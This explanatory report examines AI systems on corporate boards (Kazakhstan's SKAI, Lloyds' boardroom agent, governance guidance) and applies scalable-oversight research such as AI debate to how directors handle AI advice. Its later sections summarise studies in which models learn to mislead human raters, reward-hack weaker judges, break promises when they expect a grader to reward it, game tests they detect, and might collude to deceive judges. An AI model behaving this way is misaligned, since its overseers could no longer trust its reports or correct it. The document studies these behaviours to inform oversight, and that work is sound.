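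On 11 November 2026 the authorities detained Zhakupov on suspicion of a corruption-related offence, Smolina reports, and the government replaced him on 1 December. There is no public evidence that SKAI had any information about the matter. The president has given officials a month to propose reforms of the fund, which could decide whether the pilot continues. He complained, among other things, that Samruk-Kazyna sets its own purchasing rules, does the buying and checks its own compliance. SKAI's figures at its first meeting were also about purchasing, and although SKAI had a seat on the board, they came from the organisation the board was supposed to supervise, as the figures in a management report would have.

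### The case for AI directors

The fullest argument for a lawful version of SKAI is the legal scholar Zhaoyi Li's 2024 article *Artificial Fiduciaries*, which Heminway (2026) summarises and questions in *Bots as Corporate Directors?* Li proposes that companies appoint AI systems as independent directors, always in a minority on the board. She expects them to reduce the problems of self-serving managers, directors whose independence is doubtful, and boards of uneven quality. In her view, a digital director should be something between a tool and a human fiduciary, who owes the company legal duties.

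Li accepts that this would require new laws. Legislators would have to drop the rule that directors must be human, but set a minimum number of human directors. They would also have to fix AI directors' terms and voting rights and let shareholders sue AI directors. Courts would judge an AI director's output by the standards they apply to people, and would consider the quality of its training data and whether its developers were impartial.

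Suing an AI system makes sense only if someone else can pay, because the system owns nothing. Li's proposal builds on an earlier one by Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson, who suggested that companies could hire firms to provide board services. If such a firm supplied an AI director, it could carry insurance, and it could lose a lawsuit and its other clients. This largely answers the objection that a machine cannot be sued, but it also means that the firm would effectively be the director, rather than the system.

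Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ told Birchall that nobody can vouch that a bot is "fit and proper to sit on a board". The Australian court banned Matthias Bekier and Paula Martin from managing companies. A regulator could likewise ban an AI system from every board at once, but the supplier could release a new version the following month. A ban on a person is more serious because it ends or interrupts a career, and other executives know it could happen to them.

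Human directors seldom pay damages for their mistakes either. Delaware companies excuse honest carelessness, and the claims against Star's non-executives failed. Much of the pressure on careless but honest directors comes from concern for their reputation and the prospect of explaining themselves in public. An AI system feels no shame, and its supplier will feel it only if people link the supplier to the failure. But shame also makes directors defend bad decisions and keep quiet in meetings, so a lack of shame has some advantages.

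The best argument for AI directors is independence, because a system does not want another term or good relations with the chief executive. But if management chooses its data and instructions, the system may be less independent than an ordinary outside director. Birchall reports that one chief executive, told about an AI board product, said he would immediately replace a couple of his directors with it, partly to make the others nervous. Directors are supposed to be able to dismiss the chief executive, so he should not choose their replacements.

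INSEAD's summary of the Wharton experiment cites a poll of 500 chief executives in which 94% believed that AI could give better counsel than at least one of their directors. A chief executive with a board of ten could believe this while thinking the other nine directors give better counsel than AI. The poll also measures the opinions of people whom boards supervise.

Heminway is not persuaded that companies should start appointing AI directors, but she asks how different they would be from the public AI tools that directors already rely on. Delaware may soon make the question more pressing, as the state has announced plans for an "Artificial Intelligence Company", a legal entity that AI would direct. Li wants human directors to outnumber AI directors, but this entity would have no human directors at all.

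### A vote and advice

An AI system's advice can affect a board's decision more than its vote does. Samruk-Kazyna's board has seven human members and SKAI, and decides by simple majority. If everyone votes and a tie defeats a proposal, a proposal needs five of eight votes with SKAI on the board, compared with four of seven without it.

The table assumes that the human directors decide independently and that each has the same probability of supporting the proposal. In the last column, the system has no vote, but every director reads its critical advice, which lowers that probability by an assumed 20 percentage points.

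| Each director's probability of support | Proposal passes with no AI involved | Passes if the AI system votes against | Passes if the AI system only advises against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71% | 42% | 29% |
| 80% | 97% | 85% | 71% |
| 90% | 99.7% | 97% | 87% |

Under these rules, SKAI's vote in favour would never change the outcome, because the proposal would still need four human supporters. Its vote against would matter only when the human directors split four to three in favour. Boards usually look for agreement before they vote, so close votes are probably rarer than the table implies. Advice can influence all seven directors, depending on how persuasive it is. In the table's first row, it would have to lower each director's probability of support by about 14 percentage points to have the same effect as SKAI's vote against.

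An experiment that gave an AI system a vote suggests that having one also brings less influence than it seems to. Zheng and colleagues had 20 English teachers in China work in pairs with the system to rank three students' essays, with one vote for each teacher and one for the system. Each group member ranked the essays alone and explained the ranking, then the group discussed the differences for 15 minutes and voted. The teachers thought the system could make the result fairer, but it stayed in a secondary role because it could not take in their opinions or follow the discussion. Current models do both much better, so an AI system may now have more influence in a meeting. The same paper cites earlier research in which a simulated agent's recommendations swayed groups of students whether or not the recommendations were true.

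An AI's influence is easier to trace when it has a formal vote. If SKAI votes against a purchase, the minutes can show this, and anyone reading them can see whether its vote changed the result. If seven directors have all read the same AI analysis before voting, the minutes show only seven human votes. Nobody can tell afterwards how many of those votes came from the analysis, and the directors may not know themselves. Samruk-Kazyna has given up part of this advantage by publishing SKAI's attendance but not its votes.

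A voting system also gives advice whenever the other directors hear its recommendations. If they assume that SKAI has processed all the papers, as it presumably has, they may check less themselves, as the recruiters did with the more accurate system. Article 54 would not prevent this if SKAI lost its vote but kept advising the board.

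## Lloyds Banking Group's boardroom agent and the rules boards set for AI

Few boards are likely to copy Kazakhstan and give an AI system a vote. The system at Lloyds Banking Group, one of Britain's largest banks, is closer to what most companies would consider because it advises people but does not vote. Birchall reports that in April 2026 Lloyds became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the biggest companies on the London Stock Exchange, to acknowledge using an AI agent in its boardroom work.

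### What Lloyds has made public

Board Intelligence, Pippa Begg's firm, supplies the agent. Lloyds's executives and directors use it to review confidential papers, prepare for meetings and check decisions for bias, according to Retail Banker International. Nicola Putland, the bank's corporate governance director, said Lloyds was "trialling AI tools" to get faster analysis and a broader range of perspectives. Board Intelligence says it trained the agent to help with cybersecurity, sustainability, financial analysis, and mergers and acquisitions.

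For now the agent mainly helps executives prepare, so it may first affect the people whom the board supervises. An executive who has rehearsed the likely questions will answer them more smoothly, which could improve the discussion or make a weak proposal harder to spot. Quinn reports in *Lloyds Trials AI “Boardroom Bot” in FTSE First* that Begg calls the current version "step one". Begg imagines a later version that interrupts a meeting to disagree, or to warn directors that they are falling into a trap.

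Quinn also says the agent works in a controlled environment with strict access controls, and that it would have no vote even if it joined meetings. Lloyds itself does not appear to have published any limits on the agent, beyond Putland's remark that AI has potential when people use it "carefully and responsibly".

The bank also does not appear to have disclosed which model the agent runs on, whether it sees any material that managers did not choose, whether directors must tell one another when they have used it, or whether anyone keeps a record of their questions. Lloyds has controls for its other AI systems, and its model risk office has ultimate responsibility for introducing those controls, according to *Lloyds draws a (second) line on AI risk*. Whether that responsibility covers the board's agent is not public.

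Begg says the agent could reduce "human bias" in decisions such as takeovers. Neither company seems to have published a test of this, although one would be easy to run. Staff could give the agent two versions of the papers for an old deal, identical except that the chief executive strongly endorses the deal in one. If the agent's advice changed, it would be passing on a bias it was supposed to reduce.

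### What professional bodies tell boards to do

Many boards have no rules for AI. *AI is in Norwegian boardrooms* (Kragh, 2026) reports a survey of 777 Norwegian board members in which most boards had no rules on what data members could give an AI system. Nearly half of US public companies have not formally enabled or standardised AI for board work, according to *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026).

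Boards that want rules can turn to the professional bodies for directors and company secretaries. In July, the UK's Chartered Governance Institute published a set of good practices in *Equipping Governance Professionals to Lead AI Conversations*, written mainly by Dotto (2026). The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) offers *AI use by directors and boards*, and New Zealand's Institute of Directors (2026) has a guide with a printable checklist.

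| Rule | UK | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved tools | Define approved uses and check suppliers | Put board papers only into tools the organisation has vetted | Keep sensitive information out of public AI models |
| Disclosure | Make outputs traceable to data, prompts and human decisions | List the board's AI use in the company's AI register | Managers label AI-assisted papers and cite sources; directors disclose their own use |
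| Reading the sources | People verify what AI drafts | A summary never replaces the board pack | Read the papers in full |
| Records | Log prompts and human overrides | Set rules for keeping prompts and answers | Keep transcripts only until the minutes are finished |
| Decisions for humans | AI has no discretion over directors' duties | Directors decide, and speak before anyone prompts the AI | Human judgment is the final authority |

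These rules come from interviews, roundtables and professional experience. AICD says it wrote its guide to start conversations, not to define good practice. A rule can be sensible without experimental support, but the evidence that these rules change people's decisions is much stronger for some than for others.

### Rules that mainly produce records

Approved tools protect confidentiality, but a director can defer to an approved chatbot as easily as to a public one. Valeska Bloch, a partner at the law firm Allens, says in AICD's *Using AI on board papers* that the most common mistake she sees directors make with AI is using unauthorised tools on board papers. A rule against unauthorised tools works only if the company gives directors an approved one, and AICD lists directors' lack of access to company AI systems among the barriers to adoption. Of the 73 governance professionals who answered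 the question in Dotto's survey, 49 said people in their organisation used public AI tools without permission at least occasionally.

Labels on AI-assisted papers are easy to add, but they may discourage honesty. Schilke and Reimann reported in 2025 that, across 13 experiments, people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not. A finance chief therefore has a reason to leave the label off. Once every paper carries a label, directors will also learn little from it. Lumsden (2026), in *AI governance*, more usefully suggests that boards should know why managers used AI, how they tested it, where people overrode it and who answers for the result. For example, a note explaining why the finance chief cut the AI system's growth forecast from 9% to 5% gives directors a decision they can question.

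A human sign-off may also be weaker in practice than it looks on paper. In Dotto's survey, 46 of 73 respondents said their organisation had a person check AI-generated content, but only 5 said it had a formal policy for switching an AI system off. Dotto notes that the check increasingly comes after the system has produced its output. By then the reviewer has seen an answer. According to the review formula, her check helps only if she catches errors far more often than she changes correct answers to wrong ones.

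Reserving decisions for humans changes less than the other rules do. New Zealand's law already requires directors to be human, and a board can cast every vote itself and still follow all of the AI's recommendations. The rule would matter more if it listed the subjects on which directors must form a view before they consult AI. Clifford Chance's *Generative AI tools in the boardroom?* (2026) recommends listing subjects, such as acquisitions and cyber incidents, for which a board restricts AI tools in meetings, but it focuses mainly on confidentiality and lawsuits and mostly addresses note-taking software.

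Asking directors to record their reasons can improve their thinking or merely lead them to justify a decision, depending on when the board asks. Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of accountability experiments found that people thought more carefully mainly when they knew, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain themselves to someone whose view they did not know. People who had already committed themselves tended to defend their choice. A secretary who collects reasons after the vote will get a tidy record, much as boards did with fairness opinions, whereas asking a week earlier may change the vote.

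Advice on keeping records also differs. Dotto wants AI outputs to remain traceable, while Clifford Chance advises deleting transcripts, chat histories and other AI-generated meeting material once the board has approved the minutes, unless a lawsuit or investigation requires the company to keep them. A board could reasonably do both by deleting the word-for-word transcript, which makes people guarded, and keeping the prompts and outputs behind any figure on which the decision depended.

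### Writing down a view before asking the machine

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed in 2021 that putting a small obstacle in front of a machine's advice can reduce overreliance on it. They asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal so that it contained fewer carbohydrates but tasted similar. A simulated AI system gave suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These three groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so directors will probably skip such a rule if their board makes it voluntary.

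Later studies suggest that deciding first makes people more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays in 2022. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI system's advice agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer. Agudo and colleagues found in 2024 that wrong advice did more damage when people saw it before making their own judgment. But the physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial improved with AI whether they saw its advice before or after forming their own view.

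Deciding before seeing the advice therefore helps most when the advice is poor. It could hurt when the advice is excellent and people stick to their first answer, as the pathologists mostly did.

The rule also helps boards because they have several members. AICD advises chairs to let directors contribute before anyone prompts the AI, to avoid anchoring, which means staying too close to the first answer heard. But directors who speak in turn can also anchor on each other's answers. If they all write their views privately, the chair gets a separate judgment from each.

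### Seven directors and one AI system

Suppose a board of seven must answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an acquisition will earn back its cost. Each director is right 65% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least four are right:

P = Σ C(7, k) × 0.65^k × 0.35^(7−k), for k from 4 to 7.

C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose which k directors are right. Exactly four directors are right 27% of the time, five 30%, six 18% and all seven 5%, so the majority is right about 80% of the time.

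If all seven directors adopt one AI system's answer, the board is right exactly as often as the system. Following a system that is right 75% of the time would raise each director's accuracy from 65% to 75% but lower the board's from 80% to 75%. The board should simply copy the system only if the system is right more than 80% of the time.

The board could do better by combining its own judgment with the system's. Suppose the system is also right 80% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the directors'. If the directors write down their answers first, then follow the system unless at least five of the seven disagree with it, they are right 86% of the time, more often than they or the system would be alone. The benefit shrinks as systems improve. If the system is right 95% of the time, the best rule is to override it only when at least six directors disagree, and that raises accuracy by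 just 0.3 percentage points.

Real directors' errors are not independent, because the directors read the same pack from the same managers. Suppose the pack leaves out something important in a quarter of decisions, and each director is right 35% of the time in those decisions and 75% of the time in the rest. Each director's average is still 65%.

| Quality of the pack | Share of decisions | Each director is right | The majority is right |
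|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 75% | 75% | 93% |
| Misleading | 25% | 35% | 20% |
| All decisions | 100% | 65% | 75% |

The majority's accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. When the pack misleads the directors, they do worse together than any one of them would alone, because a vote amplifies whatever most of them believe. A larger board would not help. The AI system can now beat the majority with lower accuracy than before, but if it has read only the same pack, it will probably get the same decisions wrong.

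Discussion does not reliably solve this either. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 studies of group decisions and found that groups talked far more about facts everyone knew than about facts only one member knew. Groups were eight times less likely to find the right answer when the crucial facts were scattered among members than when every member had all of them. Directors should therefore write down how they would vote and what they know that is not in the board papers.

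AICD thinks shared AI tools may cause less groupthink than boards fear, because chatbots have some randomness and will give directors different answers to similar questions. The wording will differ, but seven copies of one model still have the same blind spots. Switching to another company's model helps less than one might expect. In 2025, Kim and colleagues found that when two language models both got a question wrong in one large set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A director who has visited the target's factory is more likely to catch a shared error than a second chatbot is.

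### Explanations that directors can check

Explanations did little to protect physicians from wrong advice, but Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations reduced overreliance when they made an answer much easier to check than to work out. Their five studies included 731 people, many of whom worked on mazes with an AI system's help. A path drawn through a difficult maze helps because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall.

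In a board paper, the closest equivalent to a drawn path is a page reference. If an AI valuation gives competitor earnings of $30 million and cites page 94 of the accounts, a director can check the figure in a minute, but a claim that the company has "strong fundamentals" gives her nothing to check. The New Zealand rule that managers should cite sources is therefore better supported than the accompanying rule that they should label AI-assisted content.

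The evidence is weaker for requiring directors to read every page, which is unrealistic with packs as long as Star's. AICD is right that a regulator will not accept a summary as a substitute for reading the pack, so the board needs one short enough to read. For the largest decisions, directors can then check the few figures that would change their vote against the original documents.

### An AI system that argues against the deal

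In a 1986 study, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared ways for groups to make decisions, using business students and a company case. Groups in which some members had to argue against the proposal made better recommendations than groups that simply sought consensus, but the consensus groups were happier and keener to keep working together. This helps explain why a board might want an AI system, rather than its own members, to argue against proposals.

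But an assigned devil's advocate has less effect than a colleague who sincerely disagrees. Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that sincere dissent led people to think more widely, while an assigned devil's advocate could lead them to think up more support for their original view. An AI system instructed to object to every deal has the same assigned role.

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues tested an AI devil's advocate with groups making decisions using a separate AI system's recommendation. A language model argued against either that recommendation or the majority's view. The researchers found some evidence that arguing against the recommendation helped groups judge when to rely on it, and it did not add much to their workload. For boards, this suggests directing objections at the advice, particularly when it comes from an AI system.

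There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. According to AICD, Women for Election, an Australian non-profit, had a closed AI model attack its board's positions during a strategy day in 2025 and then suggest remedies. The organisers thought the model had challenged groupthink, but they needed a skilled facilitator to prompt it. Its replies interrupted the conversation and its spoken voice distracted people, so Begg's plan to have Lloyds's agent interrupt meetings could cause similar problems. The trial does not show whether the board's decisions were any better.

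### An acquisition from paper to minutes

In the earlier example, an AI system advised a manufacturer to pay $300 million for a competitor, ten times the competitor's annual earnings of $30 million. This time, the manufacturer's seven directors follow the rules that have some evidence behind them.

The finance chief drafts the valuation with AI. She cites a page of the competitor's accounts next to each figure that affects the price, and adds two lines on what she checked and changed. She misses that $6 million of the earnings came from an insurance payout, because the payout appears only in a note near the back.

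A week before the meeting, each director reads her paper and checks the $30 million against the accounts, where it matches. Each then writes half a page without consulting AI and sends it to the company secretary. It gives a provisional vote, the highest acceptable price, the main reason and one relevant fact that is not in the paper. Five would buy and two would not. One of the two, who used to work in the industry, mentions that the competitor had a serious factory fire last year.

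The secretary circulates the reasons and the extra facts but holds back the votes, so that nobody is swayed by the majority. Staff then give the approved AI system the directors' facts and ask for the strongest case against the deal, with page references. The system connects the fire to the note about the payout. A director confirms this on the cited page, which cuts the valuation to $240 million.

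At the meeting, the chair calls first on the director who mentioned the fire, because she has real doubts. The board decides that the competitor's patents justify paying a little more than the corrected valuation, and authorises a bid of up to $260 million. One director votes no. The minutes record the correction, who checked the AI system's work, why the board was willing to bid more than $240 million, and the vote against.

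| Step | Extra time (rough estimate) |
|---|---|
| Finance chief links figures to their sources | 3 hours |
| Directors trace the main figures | 30 minutes each |
| Directors write down their own views | 30 minutes each |
| Staff prepare the AI system's case against the deal | 2 hours |
| Directors read it | 20 minutes each |
| Longer discussion, starting with the doubter | 30 minutes each |
| Secretary writes fuller minutes | 1 hour |

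That comes to almost two hours for each director and about 19 hours for everyone combined, which is small compared with the $40 million or more that the company saves. But this is an easy case, because the payout was in the accounts and somebody remembered the fire. If the competitor had hidden the payout, the same 19 hours might have found nothing. Directors also couldn't spend two extra hours on each of the ten papers in a typical pack, so the chair has to choose the one or two decisions that deserve the time, preferably before management sends out the papers.

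## Overseeing an adviser who knows more: AI experiments and the board

The manufacturer's directors found the insurance payout because it was in the accounts and one of them remembered a fire. Once they knew where to look, they could check it. AI researchers are preparing for work that the person approving it could not check even if they knew where to look, a problem they call scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs.

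The problem arises in training, because developers improve language models partly by having people rate answers and rewarding the kind the raters prefer. Raters who cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible but wrong one will reward both. A board is in a similar position when it approves work it cannot redo.

### Who has compared the two

Cotra (2021) compared training a very capable model to hiring in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*. In the version from Cotra's interview *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, an eight-year-old inherits a $1 trillion company and must hire an adult to run it. The child sees no CVs or references and can judge the candidates only by a trial the child designs. Choosing a chief executive is also one of a board's main tasks.

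The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, drew lessons for AI from corporate governance. After OpenAI's board upheaval that November, the law professor Roberto Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, asked what lessons each field held for the other. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) connects scalable oversight to older research by economists and lawyers on monitoring human agents. None of these works appears to apply the oversight experiments to how directors should treat AI advice. The applications to boards below are therefore inferences, which nobody has tested on a real board.

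### Debate, step by step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems compete for a human judge's vote. Each answers the same question, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

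In their example, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of arguments for either place, because each system raises only the objection it expects to be hardest to answer. They continue until the judge can settle the remaining point.

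Irving and colleagues also show how a judge could check a claim that rests on more evidence than the judge can read. Their example counts prime numbers, but the method works for any total. Suppose an AI system says that a competitor's 1,024 customer contracts will bring in $80 million next year, and its opponent disputes this. The system must split its figure, say into $45 million from the first 512 contracts and $35 million from the rest, and a director checks that the two add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent names it. The system then splits that half in the same way. After ten splits, the director has checked ten sums and has one contract left to read.

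In theory, if the debaters are perfect, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE. With a single adviser, she could settle only problems whose answers have a short proof, a class called NP. In practice, the opponent has to know where the error is, and the evidence, such as a contract, has to be genuine. Irving and colleagues compare debate without reliable evidence to arguing over how a coin landed when nobody ever reveals it.

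Debate was meant mainly as a training method. If systems practise against each other many times and dishonest answers lose, they should learn to answer honestly even when there is no debate. Directors who ask two ordinary chatbots to argue get the format without this training, as the judges did in most of the experiments.

### Early experiments with weaker judges

Bowman and colleagues studied people supervising an AI system that knew more than they did but less than experts. The researchers could then use expert knowledge to check whether the supervisors had succeeded. Participants answered specialised exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story with a five-minute limit, and could consult an AI assistant that often made mistakes. With its help they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had without it. These results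 come from only four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group for beating the assistant without any help, whereas a board would want to keep a director who could do that.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of an AI model read a science-fiction story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judges could not read the story, but software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a single AI adviser that argued for one answer and took their questions (a setup called consultancy), and 88% after a debate. When the researchers made the models more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate after debates but less accurate with a single adviser.

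The adviser in that experiment argued for the wrong answer half the time, which few real advisers do. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, as a banker or chatbot would. The judges, which were AI models, found the adviser equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. When the adviser had to debate an opponent, the judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice, though slightly worse at accepting a right one.

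Across all nine tasks in the 2024 study, judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser. Judging alone is a fairer comparison. Debate clearly improved on it when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but helped a little or not at all on mathematics, logic and other questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. The same is true of a director advised by one chatbot or a board advised by one bank.

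### Newer results, with people and at scale

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects. About half started with a mistaken belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, people picked the correct one of two claims 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. Those who questioned a single adviser scored 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Debate corrected many mistakes, but people were still only a little more accurate than chance.

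Combining the judges' votes helped more. When the researchers grouped judges' answers after the debate and gave more weight to confident judges, the groups were right 65.3% of the time. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before judges talked the debate over and 62.2% afterwards. This further supports collecting directors' views before the meeting.

AI judges gained little from debates, and some got worse. Having a third AI system pick the winner might save directors' time, but less evidence supports it than supports asking the directors.

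Debaters can also win by style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with a known culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, faulty logic or an early claim meant to stick in the reader's mind. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent person. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so unselected speeches would probably have less effect.

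Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how well weaker AI models can oversee stronger ones as the gap in ability grows. They rated the models like chess players, on a scale where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. They then calculated how often a trusted model could oversee one 400 points stronger, if necessary by first overseeing intermediate models that then helped with the next step. The success rate was 51.7% for debate, 10.0% for spotting flaws that a model had deliberately hidden in computer code, and 9.4% for preventing a simulated escape. A judge who guesses between two sides is right half the time, so debate's higher rate partly reflects chance.

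Every link in such a chain has to work. If three links each work 80% of the time, all three work at once only 51% of the time. A board has such a chain if it relies on a finance chief who relies on software to monitor an AI adviser.

The best evidence for debate as a training method comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge, and its rewards rose while its answers got worse. With an opponent that criticised its solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without an opponent and 77.3% when it was trained on the correct answers. But the opponent also learned to fool the judge, by writing at length,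 until the researchers limited it to 150 words.

### Winning approval without being right

An AI system can learn to mislead its supervisors without being told to. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used a standard method, training small models on rewards that imitated human approval. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each of the models' answers to questions about stories, and 10 students ten minutes to judge each of the models' computer programs. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. In one version of the story task, people approved 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% afterwards. The models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence.

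The researchers had noticed that people checking programs usually tried only a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded the model for any program that passed the two simplest ones. It learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed in other cases and were harder to read. Managers who know which two questions a board always asks could likewise prepare a paper that answers those two well but is wrong elsewhere and harder to read.

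Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model does what its developers intend or what it expects a grader to reward. The two usually coincide, so you can't tell from a good record which one the model is doing. The researchers took intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained some copies on invented documents describing a grader who rewarded finishing the task, and others on documents describing a grader who rewarded honesty. The copies then had to choose between finishing a programming task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

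| Version of the model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

OpenAI's finished products go through safety training that these versions lacked, so the percentages don't describe the chatbots a director might use. The experiment does show that training for capability alone can make a model's honesty depend on what it predicts will earn approval. Rural/Metro's directors could read in their contract that RBC's fee depended on a sale, but an AI system comes with no document describing what it has learned to associate with approval.

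A system that does aim for approval now has the skill to get it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Fifty-six elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people's views on British policy issues by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7p and AI by about 21p.

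The AI's advantage came mainly from the number of claims it made. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and people could barely tell the accurate ones from the inaccurate ones. When the researchers held it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Most of the effect faded within 5 to 10 months, but a board votes long before then. Length limits also helped in the debate experiments, so a board that stages a debate should keep the speeches short.

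### Two systems argue about an acquisition

Suppose the manufacturer's board is again considering whether to buy its competitor, this time knowing that the competitor's earnings are really $24 million a year. One AI system argues for buying it at $260 million and another argues against. Each has read all the papers, may make three statements of up to 150 words, and must cite a page for every fact.

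The opponent first argues that the competitor's largest customer can leave its contract if the competitor is sold, and cites page 112. The other system replies that the customer signed a new five-year contract in March without that clause, and cites page 140. A director turns to page 140 and finds the signature. Two short statements have directed her to the one page, out of hundreds, that she needs to check. The experiments suggest that debate helps most when, as here, the systems have read something the judge hasn't.

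Next, the opponent argues that the smaller customers will move to a cheaper foreign rival within five years, and the other system disagrees. The directors can't settle this by checking a page. In every experiment above, the researchers knew the right answer and could count how often the judges found it. The directors would not know whether the debate had improved their judgment or just made them more confident.

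Directors could track how often their verdicts after such debates are right, but it would take too long. If they are right 60% of the time, they would need about 150 decisions with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% threshold, that they do better than a coin toss. A board that makes two acquisitions a year and waits five years for each result would need about 80 years.

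Both systems could also make the same mistake. If the competitor has invented $6 million of sales, both will quote the false figures from its accounts, and software can confirm that the quotations appear there but not that the accounts are true. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might even cooperate to deceive the judge.

Using several copies of one model as judges would add little protection. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three copies, an outvoted judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while one with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. Giving the opponent material that the seller didn't choose, such as court records or customer interviews, would probably help more.

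The board must also decide whether to close the competitor's factory, on which a town depends, and how much debt it is willing to carry. Debate can still help here. In the holiday example, the judge chose between Alaska and Bali based on personal preferences, using facts the systems supplied. But seven directors may have different preferences, and a system could win the debate by guessing their sympathies.

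The systems' instructions can also decide part of the question in advance. According to *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), AI models instructed to seek profit were more inclined to dismiss safety concerns in borderline cases. The experiment was simple, with one document per trial. Still, if both debaters are told to argue about shareholder returns, neither has much reason to mention a danger to workers that would cost the company little. The directors could limit the debate to facts and forecasts, and write down for themselves what they would give up to get the deal.

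### Which of a board's safeguards would work on AI

Boards already rely on separate advisers and auditors, committees, and the knowledge that a court may later examine what they did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers which of these safeguards could carry over to AI agents. It concludes that companies can still divide duties so that nobody both proposes and approves an important action, keep audit trails and check their suppliers, although dismissal and liability do not deter an AI agent.

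| Safeguard | Possible version for AI oversight | Does it need someone who can suffer consequences? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate advisers | A second system with different training, data and instructions | No, but it needs different errors |
| Auditors | Testers who plant known errors and check samples of the system's work | Yes, the testers |
| Committees | Different systems or people to propose, check and approve | Only where people approve |
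| Inspection in court | Complete logs, and repeat runs with one input changed | Not to find out what happened, but to act on it |
| Personal liability | A named person or firm that answers for the system | Yes |

A second AI adviser could fail the way Rural/Metro's second bank did, because two models trained to please similar raters may share a weakness.

Audits and court inspection are more contested. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) argues that audits, testimony and the exchange of documents in lawsuits work poorly for opaque AI systems. The argument is good for testimony but weaker for audits, because an auditor can find a false invoice without knowing what the accountant was thinking.

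If a company keeps the version of the model, the papers and the prompts, an investigator could also repeat the AI system's advice with one fact changed. No court can do this with a banker. The judge in Rural/Metro could not ask RBC to value the company again without the hope of lending fees, to see whether the price changed. Højmark and colleagues ran a similar experiment when they gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs about its grader. But some models in that study detected that they were in a test and gave the answer they predicted would look good, so investigators would need realistic tests.

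Liability is the hardest to transfer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economics of agency, which studies what it costs an owner to have someone else make decisions. Shareholders can pay managers in shares so that both gain from the same results, but the book argues that this cannot work on an AI agent because it has no interests of its own. That leaves monitoring the agent and building in limits on what it can do.

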